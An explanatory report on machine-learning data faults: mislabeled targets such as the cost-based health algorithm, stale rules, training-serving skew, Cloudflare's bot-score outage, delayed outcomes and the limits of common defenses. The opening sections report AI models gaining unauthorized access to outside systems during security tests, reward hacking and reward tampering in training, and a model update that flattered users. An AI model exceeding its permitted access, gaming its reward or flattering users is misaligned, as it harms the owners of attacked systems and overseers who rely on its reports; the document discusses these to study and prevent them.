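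In the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies named their training environments as one source of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misbehavior.

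In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. One of the reward-hacking habits had spread beyond the training environments where the model learned it. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to them for about a month from April and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings. It returned the flagged environments to the mix only after fixing them.

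Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings from automatic monitors as false alarms, so defective environments stayed in training longer than they should have. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for models it had not yet released. The pause lasted several weeks. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

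Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated security tests, this model attacked systems outside its task and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This is strong evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model more dangerous in other settings. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because the experiment used only vulnerable environments, which are a minority in normal training.

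A later investigation supports this caution. Anthropic looked for the cause of one fault behind its incidents, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems under attack were real. It found no single cause in training, and the tendency didn't become more common as reinforcement learning went on. The company has still renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behavior.

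OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the model's later behavior. Tasks without a known solution were another factor. The security test where the incident occurred had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up.

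OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company trained and tested smaller models. The company now monitors for misbehavior during all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity.

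It is also changing what it rewards. More of its environments will check how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and will reward the model for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. A model given an impossible task could then earn a reward without cheating. But the programs that check whether a task is impossible are verifiers too, and if they too often classify solvable tasks as impossible, models may learn to give up on hard tasks they could have solved.

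## Data faults outside the labeling step

A team can check every label against its written definition, find no mistakes, and still deploy a model that makes bad decisions. The definition may not match what the product is for, or the world may have changed since the team wrote it. The data the model receives in use can also differ from its training data. Programs that search for wrong labels mostly miss these faults.

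### A label that records the wrong quantity

American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health needs. This help is expensive, so they use software to predict who needs it most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used example of these software programs in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

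The program's label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, which is available in insurance records. The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later medical costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Cost is a poor measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including worse access to care, less trust in the health system and discrimination. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White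 patients.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically. The study's most quoted result is that this share would rise to 46.5% without the bias. That figure comes from a simulation, not from a model trained on a new label. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models that differed only in their labels, and compared the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

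| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The illness model also covered almost as much of the avoidable cost as the cost model did. Because these programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, even a hospital that wants to save money may have little reason to prefer the cost label.

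The program's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the label was changed to one that combined health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

To catch this kind of fault, a team has to compare its label, group by group, with a separate measure of what it wants to know. Comparing the model's predictions with the cost label for each race would have found almost no problem. Diagnoses aren't a perfect measure of need either, since a patient has to see a doctor to get one. But the researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, and Black patients were sicker by those measures too.

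### Rules that go stale

A rule can start giving wrong labels without anyone editing it. Suppose that in 2019 an assistant's engineers wrote "if the question contains 'corona', label it Drinks". By March 2020, most questions with that word were about a virus. Changes to a product can also make existing labels wrong. When Google widened a product category, it could no longer rely on its old negative labels.

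Not every change in the data makes a rule or model wrong. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2022) uses the example of predicting whether a New York taxi passenger will tip more than 20%. On New Year's Eve, more rides than usual start near Times Square, which changes P(input), but a given kind of ride is as likely to earn a large tip as before. In a recession, the rides may look the same while passengers tip less, which changes P(label | input). A program that monitors only the inputs will raise an alarm on New Year's Eve and miss the recession, which is when the model needs retraining.

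Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, is a well-known failure. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, cite a report that it missed a flu peak by 140%. Stale data probably explains part of the error, because people's searches change with the news and with the search engine itself. But part of it may also have come from relying on searches that matched earlier flu seasons only by coincidence.

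Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described other changes of this kind. One said that a COVID-19 model needed completely different assumptions on day 100 of the pandemic than on day 1. Others, who worked with roadside cameras that detect traffic violations, said that even a slight camera movement could make detection fail.

The most reliable check is to label a fresh random sample by hand at regular intervals. If a rule was right on 95 of 100 examples last spring and 80 of 100 now, the drop is too large to be chance. Changes in coverage and conflict can also give warning, and they take less work to monitor because they don't require correct labels. The "corona" rule's coverage would have jumped in early 2020, and an engineer who looked at a few of the new matches would have seen why.

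### Inputs that differ between training and use

Many teams use two programs to compute the same model input. One builds the training set from stored records, and the other prepares the input when a live request arrives. If the programs differ, the deployed model receives values that were not in its training data. Engineers call this training-serving skew.

A data fault can have a trivial cause, such as inconsistent capitalization. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google product in which one text field was in lower case in live requests but in mixed case in the training data, so the model treated the same text as different values. The team converted the training text to lower case, and the model improved.

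Timing causes subtler differences. *USDB* (2026), a paper on a ByteDance data storage system, reports that the company's recommendation models often improve in tests on stored data and then do worse in live tests. A main reason is that the training data contains a different history of the user's actions from the one the live model had. Suppose a user finishes a video at 12:00 and the record reaches the database at 12:05. A recommendation made at 12:01 can't use that record. If engineers build the training set the next day and select every action timestamped before 12:01, they include the record, and the model learns to rely on information it won't have in live use.

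The usual solution is to save the complete input of every live request and train on that, which takes a lot of storage. ByteDance saves only the most recent actions and some timestamps, then rebuilds the rest from its historical data. It also has to track which records were available to the live model, because timestamps alone can't exclude records that arrived late. A team that doesn't want to rebuild its storage can save the inputs of a few thousand live requests, recompute them with the training program, and compare the two versions field by field.

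Using the same program to compute training and live values doesn't remove every difference between them. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that a correctly computed live value can still be out of date, and that the standard tools don't measure how out of date it is.

### Broken feeds and default values

Some models can't process a missing value, so engineers fill the gap with a default such as zero. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper on an Amazon tool for checking data, warns that a badly chosen default can change a model's predictions unexpectedly. Zero is particularly risky when it is also a real value. If a database failure leaves a customer's purchase count missing and the gap is filled with zero, the model receives the same count as it would for a new customer.

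An outage at the internet company Cloudflare (2025) included two versions of such a failure, one with visible errors and one without. Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each request to its customers' websites is to come from a bot. To keep up with new kinds of bots, it sends a file listing the model's inputs to its whole network every few minutes. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions caused the query that generates this file to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 inputs and the software allowed 200, but the duplicates pushed the file over that limit.

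The file crashed Cloudflare's newer software, and visitors saw error pages. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real people. Without the crashes, engineers might have taken much longer to notice the fault.

The team still had trouble finding the cause and initially suspected an attack. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. About three hours after the first errors, the team replaced the file with an earlier version, and most traffic returned to normal.

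Rejecting files with duplicate rows would have stopped Cloudflare's faulty file before it went out. The company has said it will check files it generates as strictly as files from users. For missing values, a team can record in a separate field whether each value is real or a default, and raise an alarm when the share of defaults rises.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

For some models, the label depends on what happens after the model makes its prediction. Suppose 10% of a bank's loans eventually default, but only 2% default within three months. If the bank trains on three-month-old loans and labels every loan without a default as good, four fifths of the loans that will eventually default get that label, even though each label is accurate for the loan's first three months.

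The same delay can hide a deployed model's failures, because engineers can't calculate its accuracy until they know the outcomes. Shankar and Parameswaran propose an estimate for the meantime. Suppose the tip model was right on 80% of training rides in New York's Financial District and 50% of those in Midtown. If the live data contains 100 rides from the first area and 500 from the second, the estimated accuracy is

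(0.80 × 100 + 0.50 × 500) / 600 = 55%

This accounts for changes in where rides start, but it assumes that accuracy within each area has stayed the same. If a recession lowered accuracy within areas, the estimate would not reflect the drop.

Other outcomes are never recorded. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed a product owner who works with vehicle crash data. The most severe crashes destroy the equipment that would have recorded them. The product owner said a team could study 10,000 crashes and think it understood them while missing the most important 10%, which account for 95% of fatal accidents. Those percentages are one person's estimate, but the mechanism is convincing, and collecting more data from the same equipment wouldn't help.

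Sambasivan and colleagues describe a similar gap in wildlife protection. A model in India predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers objected that the locations were wrong. The data turned out to be missing most poaching attacks. Following the model could have left other areas open to poachers.

Teams can catch late outcomes by recording when each one is due and reporting the share that is overdue for each slice of the data. To detect outcomes that never arrive, they need a count from another source. For the crashes, engineers could compare the number of fatal accidents in their data with the number in police or insurance records.

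### A reward program that reads the wrong input

In reinforcement learning, software assembles the text that a reward model or verifier scores. If that text includes something the developers meant to leave out, the model can be trained on the wrong thing even when the scoring works perfectly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, discusses an error of this kind that Anthropic disclosed. The error affected about 8% of one model's reinforcement-learning episodes and went unnoticed across three models.

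A person who knows what the input should contain can check for errors by reading 100 random examples. If 8% of the dataset is faulty, the chance that all 100 are fine is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. If only one example in 10,000 is faulty, that chance is 99%, so rare errors need an automatic test. For example, a program can change a part of the input that should not affect the reward and check whether the reward changes.

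### Why the faults surface late

In 2020, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people building AI for high-stakes uses such as health care, farming and lending. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the US, and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a data problem causes further problems later. They found at least one in 92% of the interviews and two or more in 45.3%.

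The most common kind of data fault, in 54.7% of interviews, arose when developers trained on clean data and then physical conditions such as dust, rain or badly maintained equipment changed the data the deployed model received. These faults took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. In 43.4% of interviews, developers had made decisions about data, such as which values to correct or discard, without the necessary expertise. Poor documentation caused problems in 20.8% of interviews.

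The 92% figure is based on what participants told the researchers, who recruited partly through professional contacts and counted problems of very different severity. It is therefore not the share of AI projects that fail because of data. The figure could also be too low, because participants could not report faults they never noticed.

In a smaller but more recent study, Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 people from nine organizations between April and June 2026. Nine of the interviewees worked on vehicles and other safety-critical AI. Participants described teams that each check their own source, model or test, while nobody is responsible for the whole chain. A fault can therefore pass through several stages that all look correct. In one case, an imbalance between regions in the training data became apparent only later, when the driving model tended to favor one direction.

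One participant described a coding agent that responded strangely after its stored memory became corrupted, until someone cleared the memory. Checking the training data would not have helped, because the fault was in notes the agent had accumulated while working. Only three of the 16 participants discussed agent memory in any depth, so the study can't show how common such faults are.

### What the usual defenses miss

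The table gives a rough judgment of whether four common defenses would catch each fault.

| Fault | Schema and range checks | Distribution tests | Frozen test set | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label records the wrong quantity | No | No | No, if it uses the same label | Only if someone measures the right quantity |
| Stale rule | No | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
| Different inputs in training and use | Sometimes | Often | No, if it uses stored inputs | Usually |
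| Feed full of default values | Sometimes | Usually | No, if it uses stored inputs | Usually |
| Late or missing outcomes | Only if the team expects them | Rarely | No | No |

A schema describes what each data field should contain. Google's system, which Zinkevich and colleagues describe, lets engineers specify a field's type, how many values it can have, which values it allows, and the minimum share of examples that must include it. Such checks are good at catching missing fields and impossible values, but they miss wrong values that look reasonable. In an example from Shankar and Parameswaran, engineers switch to a map service that gives distances in kilometers instead of miles. A three-mile taxi ride is then recorded as 4.8, which is also a plausible distance in miles. Engineers also have to set and maintain limits for every field, and Shankar and Parameswaran report that automatically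 generated limits miss many faults.

A distribution test compares all the values in a field with earlier ones, so it would detect that the average ride had become 61% longer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, compares the share of values below every possible cutoff in the two sets and takes the largest difference. With 1,000 examples in each set, a difference of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With a million in each, about 0.2 points is enough, and a difference that small rarely matters. Testing many fields also produces false alarms, just as testing many slices does. Setting alarms by the size of a change therefore makes more sense than setting them by its statistical significance.

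Shankar and Parameswaran suggest training a second model to tell training examples from live ones. If it can't do better than guessing, the two sets are similar. On taxi data from 2020, this method detected a change in late March, just as the accuracy of a model that predicted tips began to fall. The result is encouraging, but the start of the pandemic was an unusually easy change to detect.

Feeds that stop updating are harder to notice because their old values still look normal. Engineers can check for averages that have stopped changing. Comparing new data with past data would not have revealed the fault in the health-care program, which had used the wrong label from the start.

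Records of each label's origin, such as Overton's source tags, make faults much easier to trace and repair, though they don't detect them. If engineers discover that a rule became outdated in March, they can find every label it has produced since then. These records matter even more when a model's own outputs become training data, as they did in the goblin case. One of Gopinath and colleagues' participants said that "any data without lineage is not trustable". The records are less useful once a model has learned from many sources together, because they don't show which examples caused a particular mistake. Participants who worked on driving models had to identify those examples by experiment.

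A frozen, hand-checked test set lets a team compare this month's model with last year's on the same questions, but it can't show that users have started asking different ones. It also usually contains stored inputs, so a model can pass while the program that prepares live inputs is broken. Teams also need a fresh sample from live traffic and should report the two scores separately.

In a staged release, a new model or data file first goes to a small share of users, and engineers watch the results before extending it to everyone. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the previous version. Cloudflare's rollback worked because the company had a good earlier file, but the bad file had already reached the whole network. Sending each file to a few machines first would probably have limited the damage but slowed the response to new bots.

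Staged release only catches problems that appear quickly in something the team measures, which is why a small trial didn't stop the GPT-4o update that flattered users. A week-long trial can't show which loans will default next year. Rolling back doesn't fix a stale rule or a label that records cost instead of need, because the previous version has the same fault.
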